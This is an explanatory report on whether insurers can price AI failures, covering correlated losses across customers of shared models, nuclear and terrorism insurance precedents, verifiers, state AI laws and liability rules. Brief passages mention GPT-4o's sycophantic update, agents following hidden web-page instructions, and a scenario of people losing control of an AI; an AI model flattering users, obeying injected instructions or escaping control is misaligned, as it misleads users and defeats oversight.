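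Insurers that refuse uncertified firms will have none to compare with the certified firms they cover. They could still compare high-scoring firms with low-scoring ones among those they cover, provided they record each firm's score and not just that it passed.

A certificate may be a sign that a firm is careful without preventing any losses itself. Researchers could test whether certification makes agents safer by comparing claims before and after certification at firms that got certified because a large customer required it.

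## Can insurers price AI failures that hit many policyholders or cause catastrophe?

An insurer can pay for one customer's large losses because most of its other customers don't have them in the same year. It loses that protection if a faulty update to a foundation model causes losses at thousands of companies in the same week. The few companies that develop the largest models present a different problem, because a single loss at one of them could be more than any insurer could pay.

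### How correlation limits pooling

Correlation measures how closely two customers' losses rise and fall together, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly. If *n* customers each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average loss is

σ√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

The 1/*n* term comes from each customer's own luck and shrinks as the pool grows. The ρ term comes from causes the customers share, and it never falls below ρ/2 in a pool of two or more. With 10,000 customers and ρ = 0.01, the result is about 0.1005σ, nearly the same as the 0.1σ for 100 independent customers. Adding a million more customers would barely help, because the average for a pool with this correlation can't be more predictable than the average for 1/ρ, or 100, independent customers.

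Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of the small software companies from the earlier premium example, and they all use the same model. (These figures are invented.) In 99 years out of 100, 2% of the companies have a claim, and each claim costs $500,000. In the other year, a faulty update raises that share to 17%. Across all years, the correlation between any two companies' losses is about 0.01.

Claims cost $100 million in an ordinary year and $850 million in the bad one. The bad year raises the expected loss only from $10,000 to $10,750 per company, but the insurer must be able to survive it. If that takes an extra $700 million of capital, on which investors want 10% a year, each policy has to contribute another $7,000. The premium becomes

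($10,750 + $1,000 + $7,000) / 0.75 = $25,000

Without the shared failure it was $14,667. About 90% of the increase pays for capital that the insurer probably won't need in any given year.

A much milder pattern can produce the same correlation. If the share of companies with a claim were equally likely to be 0.7% or 3.6% each year, ρ would still be about 0.01, but the worst year would bring 360 claims instead of 1,700. An insurer therefore needs to estimate ρ and also work out what could go wrong.

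### Customers who share a model

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of foundation model deployments. If they had equal shares of that 80%, the chance that two randomly chosen customers used the same one of the three would be

3 × (0.8 / 3)² ≈ 0.21

Unequal market shares among providers would raise the average correlation between customers' losses. If that correlation is 0.05 for customers with the same provider and zero for all others, the average is about 0.011, and even the largest pool would be no more predictable than 94 independent customers. With ten providers of equal size, the maximum would be 200. An insurer could record which model each customer uses and limit how much cover it sells to any one provider's customers, but it would have to turn away a lot of business.

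The shared provider may matter less than these figures suggest. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, and that most product developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices, and less when a model keeps running but behaves badly. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many people found it sycophantic. The model kept running that week, so nothing would have triggered a company's systems to switch to the backup.

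Customers of different providers can also suffer losses at the same time. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. One kind of attack may work on every developer's models, and one court ruling can make every AI lawsuit more expensive. Agents from different firms might also trigger one another, as trading algorithms have done in sudden market crashes.

According to Trout and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread through many agents, but none has yet caused a major loss. Developers also replace their software so often that a hidden flaw may not last long, whereas a toxic chemical can produce claims for decades. Without major losses to study, insurers have almost nothing from which to estimate ρ. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly.

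### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Insurers currently manage the problem with low coverage limits and with exclusions for failures of the foundation model that the customer's product is built on. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, but warn that an insurer can't enforce one without records that show whether the model or the customer's own engineering was at fault.

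In the case of the chatbot that told a shop's customer that bleach and ammonia were safe to mix, an investigator could ask the foundation model the same question without the software company's instructions and filters. Suppose the model alone gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time, but 20% of the time when the software company's instructions tell it to be encouraging. The model has a flaw, the instructions made it ten times as likely to show, and a better filter would have caught the answer. An exclusion for losses "arising from" the model might apply to the whole loss or to none of it.

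The evidence may also disappear before anyone investigates. The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model, and if an agent followed hidden instructions on someone else's web page, that page may be gone. Insurers usually have to prove that an exclusion applies, but Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation.

An exclusion based on scale would be easier to apply. For example, a policy could exclude losses from any outage that the provider reports lasted more than eight hours, or limit the insurer's total payments for one such event to $50 million across all its customers. Either rule would protect the insurer without anyone having to explain why a model gave a particular answer. But customers would bear the uninsured losses, and CSIS notes that AI suppliers' contracts limit what customers can recover from the suppliers.

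### What cover have OpenAI and Anthropic obtained?

AI developers have less insurance than they could use. CSIS writes that OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Trout writes that neither company can buy enough cover because insurers are "balking" at their multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

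The settlement alone doesn't show that insurers refused to cover Anthropic, since ordinary policies often exclude deliberate copying. But even $300 million of cover would have paid only a fifth of the settlement.

Statistics are of limited help with so few customers. Suppose five developers each want $10 billion of cover, and each has a 1 in 400 chance of a total loss in a given year. The expected loss is $25 million per developer, or $125 million in total, so one claim would use up 80 years of premiums set at that level. Even after ten years without a claim, the insurer would have only 50 developer-years of experience, and by the 3/*n* rule it could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 6%. At 6%, the expected loss would be $600 million per developer instead of $25 million.

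The five would not be independent either, because they build similar systems and an attack on one might work on the others. An insurer would therefore have to rely on engineers' judgements of how a disaster could happen and what would stop it. Nuclear insurers have worked this way since the 1950s.

### How insurers covered nuclear reactors

Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and no insurer could cover a reactor alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability for an accident and required them to carry insurance. Insurers formed pools in which each took a small share of every reactor's risk.

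Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Nuclear Insurance*. If an accident costs more, all US reactor owners contribute to a second layer. Together, the two layers provide more than $16 billion, though Trout and colleagues give figures that add up to about $13.5 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further.

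Pooling made the risk small for each insurer. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, calculated what the worst accident would have cost the main pool, American Nuclear Insurers, in 1980. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half, leaving $230 million, about 4% of that year's profits at the insurers they studied.

The pool also adjusted each reactor's liability premium for safety. Once a reactor had run for two years, engineers rated it on factors such as radiation exposure, its record with the regulator and the condition of its containment. The rating could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, so a reactor with the worst rating paid about 63% more than one of the same size in a similar place with the best rating. At an average premium of $800,000, the difference between the best and worst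 ratings was about $400,000 a year, a small sum for a plant that cost over $1 billion.

Trout reports that these ratings agree with the regulator's reports and with a separate industry safety index, which is evidence that the engineers judged plants consistently. This agreement can't show that the ratings predict claims, because there have been almost no large claims to test them against.

Electricity companies also formed mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. One of them, Nuclear Mutual Limited, covered damage to its members' own plants. Members paid a premium each year and promised to pay up to 14 times as much after an accident. Chernick and colleagues found that the annual premium for one reactor was $1.38 million. If the premium had been the same for all 36 or so reactors in the mutual, premiums would have raised about $50 million a year, and the extra payments could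 have raised almost $700 million more. The mutual could therefore promise large payments without holding all the money in advance.

The cover still had gaps. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, property insurance provided $300 million, but estimates of the clean-up cost exceeded $1 billion. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that Price-Anderson was underfunded and gave the public "only the illusion of coverage". They wanted the electricity industry to set up its own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough cover.

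### Did nuclear insurers beat the government's estimate?

Trout uses nuclear insurance to argue that insurers can price catastrophes with very little data. According to Trout, insurers estimated that a serious accident would occur about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), which proved roughly right, while the government's latest report gave a figure of once every 20,000.

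The insurers never published the figure of 1 in 400. Chernick and colleagues worked it out from the premiums of 1981. For property insurance, the highest premium was $1.75 million for $300 million of cover. They took off 30% for expenses and assumed that 75% of the rest was for the very largest losses:

$1.75 million × 0.70 × 0.75 / $300 million ≈ 1 in 327

The lowest premium, $1 million, implied a probability of 1 in 571. Adjusting for investment income and refunds, and comparing several kinds of insurance, led to a final estimate of about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. The two mutuals' premiums were consistent with anything from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173.

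The two figures in Trout's comparison measured different events.

| Chance per reactor-year | Basis | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | Insurance premiums in 1981 | A very large insured loss, roughly comparable to an accident that closes a reactor for good |
| 1 in 20,000 | The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 | The reactor's core melts |
| 1 in 416 | One accident at large US reactors by early 1981 | An accident that closes a reactor for good |

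An accident can ruin a reactor without melting its core, so Chernick and colleagues called the government's results "not strictly comparable" with their own. They still thought the gap was suspiciously large and suggested that the government's estimate might be biased, but they acknowledged that their own method might be wrong.

The insurers set the 1981 premiums after the Three Mile Island accident, so their figure was not a forecast of it either. The 75% in the calculation came largely from the cost of that accident. Dividing one accident by the combined 416 years that large reactors had run would have given nearly the same answer.

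Other research from the time gives Trout some support. NRC (1982) describes a preliminary study of near misses that estimated one case of severe core damage every 220 to 590 reactor-years, much closer to the insurers' figure than to the government's. But according to NRC (1983), an industry review concluded that this rate was about thirty times too high, partly because reactors had become safer since Three Mile Island.

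As proof that the insurers were more accurate, Trout cites a memo by the regulator's staff, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992). Taylor reports that the danger had fallen since the 1970s but that its absolute level had "large uncertainties". Taylor doesn't mention insurers.

American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core damage accident. A rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. The insurers' figure fit the 1970s reasonably well but would have been a poor forecast for the next forty years. Keeping prices in line with a recent disaster, as these insurers did, is useful, but an AI insurer would have to set its price before the first disaster.

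### When insurers withdrew from terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial property policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. According to Trout, insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Banks often require borrowers to insure their property, so the withdrawal of terrorism coverage affected businesses that terrorists had never attacked. Trout and colleagues write that it halted major construction projects and grounded aircraft. But they attribute most of the wider economic damage to fear, and it is hard to tell how much the missing insurance added.

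Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government pays part of the insured losses from a large attack, and insurers started selling terrorism cover again. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the subsidy has created moral hazard.

AI could follow the same course if a disaster revealed cover that insurers never meant to sell. Trout finds that insurers do much better with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that cover lost business income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Working through AI disaster scenarios in advance might prevent such surprises, though insurers that see the danger clearly may exclude it sooner.

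### Who would pay for a $20 billion loss?

Several arrangements could provide more cover for AI developers. In this invented example, one of five large developers causes $20 billion of damage.

| Arrangement | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The developer's own insurance company, holding $1 billion | That company pays $1 billion and the developer owes $19 billion |
| A mutual with $2 billion in reserve | The reserve pays $2 billion and the five members pay $3.6 billion each |
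| A $500 million catastrophe bond | Investors pay $500 million and the developer owes $19.5 billion |
| Compulsory insurance with a $10 billion limit | Insurers pay $10 billion and the developer owes $10 billion |
| A government backstop for losses above $5 billion | Insurers or developers pay $5 billion and taxpayers pay $15 billion |

A captive is an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Google and Microsoft already have captives, according to Trout. A captive sets money aside for claims, and it creates little moral hazard because the firm still bears its own losses. For the same reason, it spreads no risk unless it buys reinsurance. Trout also objects that a captive is too dependent on its owner to challenge it, and that smaller developers can't afford one.

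Trout prefers a mutual, whose members would each pay for the others' disasters and so have reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research. The nuclear mutuals are an encouraging precedent, but they had dozens of members that mostly didn't compete, and Chernick and colleagues expected regulators to let those members pass the premiums on to electricity customers. AI developers compete fiercely and have secrets to protect. If one flaw caused losses at several members, a mutual of five would also fail when they most needed it, and members might be lenient with each other to keep their own premiums low.

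Developers are unlikely to form a mutual without pressure, so Trout proposes making insurance compulsory for a few specified kinds of catastrophe, but not for ordinary losses. Developers could not use captives to meet the requirement. If no mutual formed, the government could make insurers offer the cover through a joint pool, though Trout admits this would mean higher premiums and more hostile relations.

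A narrow rule would focus insurers on the dangers that markets neglect most, but someone would have to name those dangers in advance and choose a price for them. If AI experts' estimates differed as widely as the reactor estimates of 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000, one expected loss would be 50 times the other, and the premium would depend mainly on which expert the insurer believed.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who deposit the full amount and earn high interest but lose their deposit if a specified disaster happens. Holding the full amount in advance guarantees the money will be there but makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Although some people hope the interest rate would reveal how likely investors think a disaster is, Trout and colleagues doubt it because investors know much less than AI developers do. If investors demanded an extra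 8% a year, nobody could tell how much reflected their estimate of the danger and how much was compensation for their uncertainty.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, with private insurers paying first, and to introduce it in stages. Trout and colleagues add that the government could charge for the backstop, set safety conditions and tell insurers how models performed in classified tests. A backstop could keep insurers from withdrawing after a disaster. It could also encourage developers to take risks at taxpayers' expense, although they may already expect the government to rescue them.

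National schemes also leave out people abroad. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that the worst AI harms could cross borders and exceed what any one country could compensate. A US federal backstop might pay American victims of an American model and leave victims elsewhere to sue in a foreign court. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology whose benefits are less clearly shared than those of vaccines. An international fund would be difficult, Tran expects, because of rivalry between governments.

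### What no premium can cover

Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster on that scale, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. A very large company might be able to pay that much in premiums, but no insurer could pay the claim. Even the $16 billion available for accidents at American nuclear reactors would cover less than 0.2% of the loss. If people lost control of an AI system and it killed everyone, insurance could not compensate anyone because no insurers or claimants would be left.

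A government could still tax developers for such a risk. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging them through lawsuits over smaller accidents instead. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 billion, a court could add $500 million in punitive damages. Both methods would give developers a reason to be careful before a catastrophe happened, but they require an estimate of its probability, which nobody has.

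Safety requirements can work without an agreed estimate of the risk. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made owners improve their reactors' emergency cooling, control rooms and training. It could do this without first settling whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 400 or 1 in 20,000. Taylor reports that the backup water supply to one type of reactor became 5 to 100 times more reliable. The commission's staff thought such rules were a large part of the reason serious near misses became rarer, though they couldn't prove it or separate the rules' effect from that of the industry's own efforts.

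For AI, a similar rule might require a developer to show that a model won't help people make biological weapons, that thieves can't easily copy it, and that staff can shut it down. An assessor could check each of these, but a model that passed could still be unsafe.

Requirements could also make shared failures small enough to insure. In the example of the 10,000 software companies, the faulty update caused 1,500 extra claims, costing $750 million. If the provider had to release each update to 5% of its customers first, and noticed the fault before going further, there would be 75 extra claims, costing $37.5 million. The insurer would no longer need most of the $700 million of extra capital. It can't impose this requirement on a provider it doesn't insure, but it could require the software companies to wait two weeks before adopting an update, or charge less to those whose provider releases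 updates in stages.

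## Who would set the requirements, and would insurers enforce them?

An insurer that requires its customers to test their AI agents is doing part of a regulator's job. It will do that job well only if the testing is profitable for the insurer, which depends on its rivals, its customers and the law.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, while a government agency doesn't pay for the accidents it fails to prevent.

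The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* compares regulators' mandates with the choices insurers offer. A regulator usually has to decide whether every factory must install a safeguard, while an insurer can offer a discount for it, which leads the factories that can install it cheaply to do so. Insurers also turn vague legal standards into simple rules. A court asks whether a driver took reasonable care, but an insurer's claims staff may assume that the driver behind caused a rear-end collision.

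Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, reply that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. Suppose an uninsured firm's AI agent causes $100,000 of harm a year on average (the figures here are invented). Once insured, the firm grows careless and the harm rises to $130,000. The insurer then requires tests, which reduce the harm to $110,000, but that is still $10,000 more than if the firm had never bought insurance.

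There is evidence both that insurance reduces risk and that it increases it. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that basing workers' compensation premiums on past claims has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. But Trout cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

### Trout's two questions, applied to a shop

Trout tries to explain why the results differ by first asking why a firm would take too little care without insurance. The firm might be too small to pay for the damage it could cause, underestimate rare disasters, expect a government rescue, or lose money on safety research that its competitors can copy. If none of these problems exists, insurance has nothing to correct and can only add moral hazard.

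The second question is whether insurers will make the effort. They tend to do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, and more when a single loss could ruin the insurer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, it seems to reduce rare, severe accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but to have little effect on frequent small releases or even increase them.

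Trout applies the framework to the developers of the most advanced models. The answer is less encouraging for the chain of hardware shops with a chatbot, which already has some reason to be careful because injured customers sue and others shop elsewhere. Insurance could still do some good, because customers can't tell how safe the chatbot is before they use it, and the chain couldn't pay if the chatbot injured several people. The chain also has little reason to pay for tests that would mostly benefit other shops with the same chatbot.

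The chain's insurer probably won't test the chatbot for one policy, though, because the chatbot policy priced earlier cost $9,667 a year, while a quarterly test that could distinguish a good agent from a bad one cost $16,000. If the insurer covered 400 shops with the same chatbot and settings, the test would cost $40 per shop. Testing the supplier's product once, or accepting someone else's certificate, would therefore make more sense than inspecting each shop.

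### How competition can weaken requirements

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to encourage good requirements, because an insurer that prevents losses cheaply can offer a lower price. This works if the savings go to the insurer and its customer. Suppose a test reduces a firm's expected insured loss from $10,000 to $8,000, and insurers charge a premium equal to the expected loss (again, the figures are invented). If the test costs $1,000, the firm will prefer an insurer that requires it, because the premium and the test together cost $9,000, which is less than the $10,000 premium without the test. If the test costs $5,000, the firm will choose an insurer that doesn't require it. That may be the wrong choice for society if the test also prevents losses above the policy's limit or injuries that never lead to a claim.

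A lax insurer can also win customers by underestimating the risk. If it charges $7,500 because it has had few claims so far, it will undercut the strict insurer until the claims arrive. Cyber insurers didn't insist on basic security controls until ransomware had cost them a lot of money.

Rivals can also benefit from an insurer's safety work, a point Trout credits to Abraham and Schwarcz. If an insurer spends $6,000 fixing a customer's AI agent and this saves $4,000 a year in claims, it needs to keep the customer for more than a year to recover its money. But a competitor can offer the now safer customer a lower price at renewal. The insurer could make the customer pay for the fix, but the customer may refuse unless other insurers will recognise it too. A certificate that many insurers accept would make customers more willing to pay.

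With less competition, an insurer keeps more of the benefit of preventing losses. Trout cites research showing that monopoly insurers of Swiss housing invested more in prevention. But a monopoly can have the opposite incentive when courts judge carelessness by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covered every chatbot supplier and helped one of them develop a much better filter, the others might look careless for not having it, and the insurer would have to pay more claims.

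### When lawyers cost less than prevention

In this invented example, a chatbot supplier's accidents cost its insurer $60,000 a year, and the insurer can pay for prevention, lawyers or both.

| What the insurer pays for | Cost | Claims afterwards | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that prevents half the accidents | $25,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Lawyers who halve the payout for each accident | $5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
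| Both | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The filter would be worth buying on its own. But once the insurer has hired the lawyers, the filter would save only another $15,000 and cost $25,000, so the insurer doesn't buy it and just as many people get hurt.

Trout calls this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. In a 2015 study Trout cites, Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering workplace discrimination mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits and did less to make workplaces fairer.

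### Reinsurers, shared data and antitrust law

Reinsurers can counteract some of this competition. A reinsurer that covers twenty insurers benefits when any of them prevents losses, and it can refuse to cover an insurer that drops an important requirement. But reinsurers can also withdraw. According to CSIS, they stopped covering terrorism in British commercial property after the Irish Republican Army bombed London's financial district in 1992 and 1993. There is little public evidence so far that reinsurers demand particular AI tests.

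Insurers can also share their claims data. An insurer with four claims has data with a credibility of only about 0.06. If 25 such insurers pooled their data, they would have 100 claims and a credibility of √(100 / 1,082), or about 0.30. They would need to agree on definitions, such as whether a wrong refund counts as an AI failure. Trout notes that two organisations have begun to pool data on some cyber losses, more than twenty years after insurers started selling cyber cover.

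In most industries, competitors that shared this much information might break antitrust law. American insurers have an exemption. The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* traces it to a Supreme Court ruling that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which exempts most insurance business that the states regulate, though health insurance lost the exemption in 2021. Insurers can therefore pool data on AI claims and develop standard policy wording together.

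The antitrust exemption for insurers doesn't cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let states pursue claims that insurers and reinsurers had used a boycott to force changes to the Insurance Services Office's standard liability policy. Companies that insure AI systems can probably share evidence that a test predicts claims, but they would take a legal risk if they agreed to punish any insurer that didn't require the test.

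### Who should write the rules?

Insurers don't have to write the requirements they use. The main alternatives have different weaknesses.

| Rule-setter | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Good on claims, usually weak on AI | They gain from lower payouts, not always from less harm | Can change terms at renewal | Lose money on bad rules, but the public has no say |
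| Standards bodies | Can recruit engineers from industry | Depends on their owners and funders | From every quarter to every five years | Answer to members or owners |
| Licensed private verifiers | Can specialise in testing | Clients usually choose and pay them | Can update tests often | The state can take away their licence |
| Government | Can demand secret evidence, but often lacks specialists | Doesn't sell the product, but companies lobby it | Often takes years | Answers to voters and courts |

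Engineers, governments and insurers can divide the work. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes. CSIS explains that the codes have no legal force until a state or town adopts them, but that most states and towns do. Engineers work out the details, elected governments decide whether to make the codes law, and insurers charge more where enforcement is poor.

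Connecticut is trying something similar for AI. A law it passed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot starting in July 2027. The state will choose the harms to prevent, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check individual AI systems. Participation is voluntary, and firms that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them.

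A bill in Ohio would go further and have courts presume that a verified firm isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. Injured people could overcome the presumption only with strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier. An insurer would have good reason to charge verified firms less, but the discount might have little to do with safety. If the presumption defeated half of the lawsuits against a firm, the insurer could halve its estimate of payouts even if the firm's agent hurt as many people as before.

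CSIS recommends licensing verifiers and wants insurance regulators to encourage discounts for systems that pass. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS report. Verifiers could save insurers a lot of duplicated testing. But the usual US standard allows discounts only if they reflect lower expected costs, so an insurer would need some evidence that verified systems have fewer or cheaper claims.

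### Who pays the auditor?

If AI firms choose and pay their own verifiers, they may look for lenient ones, as companies did with credit rating agencies. CSIS attributes this objection to Gabriel Weil. It replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio rules forbid verifiers' staff to work for the firms they check or to own shares in those firms.

Those rules help, but a verifier that gives a client a failing result may still lose next year's fee. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a better solution. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a factory met the limit when it didn't. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These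 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

A similar system for AI could collect a fee from each firm, assign a verifier and repeat a sample of the tests. Insurers could also choose and pay the auditors themselves. Insurers have reason to want accurate results because they pay the claims, but they might skip tests for harms that their policies exclude.

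### What would AI laws tell an underwriter?

New laws will make AI firms disclose more about their risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the three main state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the audit rule. The EU dates come from CSIS.

| Law | Main disclosures | Start date | Would they change a price? |
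|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Possibly for a large developer, hardly for a shop |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | As for California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Possibly for a developer, if the insurer sees the full audit |
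| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Accuracy figures, technical documents and activity logs | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Yes, for uses such as hiring |

The state laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and mainly address catastrophes. A wrong refund or one customer's injury wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. The frameworks also describe what a developer plans to do, so two developers could publish similar ones and follow them very differently.

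The incident reports are more useful, but California's go to a state office that will publish only anonymous summaries. An insurer could require a developer to share copies of its reports as a condition of cover. New York's shorter deadline makes little difference to a policy the insurer prices once a year. SB 53 also limits penalties to $1 million and, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, doesn't focus on making developers liable for harm.

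Illinois's audits could tell an insurer whether a developer follows its own framework. CSIS warns that the state doesn't license the auditors or set standards for their independence, so an underwriter would have to find out who did the audit and what they tested. (CSIS says New York requires audits too, but Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require them every year.)

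The EU's rules come closest to what an underwriter needs. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to state its accuracy in the instructions, and the system must record what it does. An insurer could compare the stated accuracy with the logs. But the EU postponed these rules by more than a year, and they probably won't apply to a shop's chatbot, where the only requirement is to tell people that it is an AI.

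Insurers can also require customers to comply with the law. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act only for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules.

### Why unclear liability makes pricing difficult

To know what to charge, an insurer needs to know when a shop would be liable for injuries its chatbot causes, as well as how often they happen. Suppose the chatbot has a 1% chance a year of causing an injury that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year if the shop must pay for every injury, but $1,000 if it must pay only when it was careless and victims can prove this in one case out of five.

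An insurer that considers the two rules equally likely might base its price on $3,000 per shop. With 10,000 shops, it would collect $30 million for claims and then pay either $50 million or $10 million. Pooling the shops doesn't reduce this risk, because one court ruling can decide which rule applies to all of them.

American law offers several possible rules. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four that could apply to AI. (Some of the authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab.) If the hardware chain's chatbot gives dangerous advice about bleach, the outcome depends on which of these a court chooses:

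- Under negligence law, the injured customer must show that the chain failed to take reasonable care.
- Under product liability law, the customer must show that the chatbot was defective, but not that anyone was careless.
- If a court treated the chatbot like an employee, the chain would be responsible for its mistakes at work as it is for its staff's.
- The rule for abnormally dangerous activities makes firms pay even if they were careful, but it probably wouldn't apply to a shop's chatbot.

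Courts have only started to choose between these rules. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida decided that the Character.AI chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California judge decided in 2024 that job applicants could sue Workday, which sells AI hiring software, as an agent of the employers that use it. An insurer that had assumed only employers would face such claims might have charged Workday too little for its policy.

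The law may also leave open whether the policy pays. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, according to CSIS. Contracts also affect how much an insurer can recover after paying a claim. OpenAI's standard terms cap what a business customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous twelve months. If the chain's software supplier paid OpenAI $20,000 in that time, the supplier's insurer could usually recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI after paying a $1 million claim.

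The European Union has settled some of these questions. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, though each country must first write it into national law. Injured people won't have to prove carelessness, and a court can sometimes presume a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses such as Jake Moffatt's air fare.

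An underwriter still can't predict how many claims the EU's new Product Liability Directive will produce. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks it keeps the limits that made the old directive "largely ineffective". The EU also withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

### Would stricter liability help?

Trout favours clearer and stricter liability. If firms had to pay for every injury their AI caused, he argues, insurers wouldn't have to predict how courts would judge carelessness, and there would be less to litigate. In comments on a draft California policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes.

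Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance, so liability insurance would often cover the same losses again. Firms would pass on the extra cost through higher prices, and that cost could exceed the value of the added safety.

Ben-Shahar and Logue reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary products. Health insurers rarely check whether their customers buy dangerous products, while a manufacturer's liability insurer may examine its designs and quality controls. The extra insurance is therefore worth more when it leads to inspections. That supports stricter liability for a company whose chatbot hundreds of shops use, but Geistfeld's objection is stronger for a single shop that no insurer will inspect.

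### Better loss data

CSIS proposes that firms report ordinary AI failures to a voluntary, anonymous database like the one Trout and colleagues propose, which was inspired by an aviation system that receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. CSIS puts incident reporting ahead of its other proposals because it is the cheapest and the others depend on the data it would collect.

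Voluntary reports would help actuaries less than CSIS expects in estimating how often AI systems fail. Like the public incident counts, the reports wouldn't show how often AI worked correctly or what each failure cost an insurer. To set prices, insurers would have to combine their paid claims with records of how much their customers use AI.

CSIS also argues that reports of AI incidents are safer to share than reports of software flaws, because they seldom help attackers. That is true of a report that a chatbot invented a refund policy, but a detailed report of a successful prompt injection could show criminals how to repeat it.

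### Should insurance be compulsory?

Massachusetts began requiring drivers to buy liability insurance in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. One reason for such a rule is that people who can't pay for the damage they cause have less incentive to prevent it.

In a hypothetical example, a small company has $200,000 in assets and an AI agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $200,000, so its own expected loss is $2,000. A $10,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25,000 of expected damage but save the company only $1,000, so the company wouldn't buy it.

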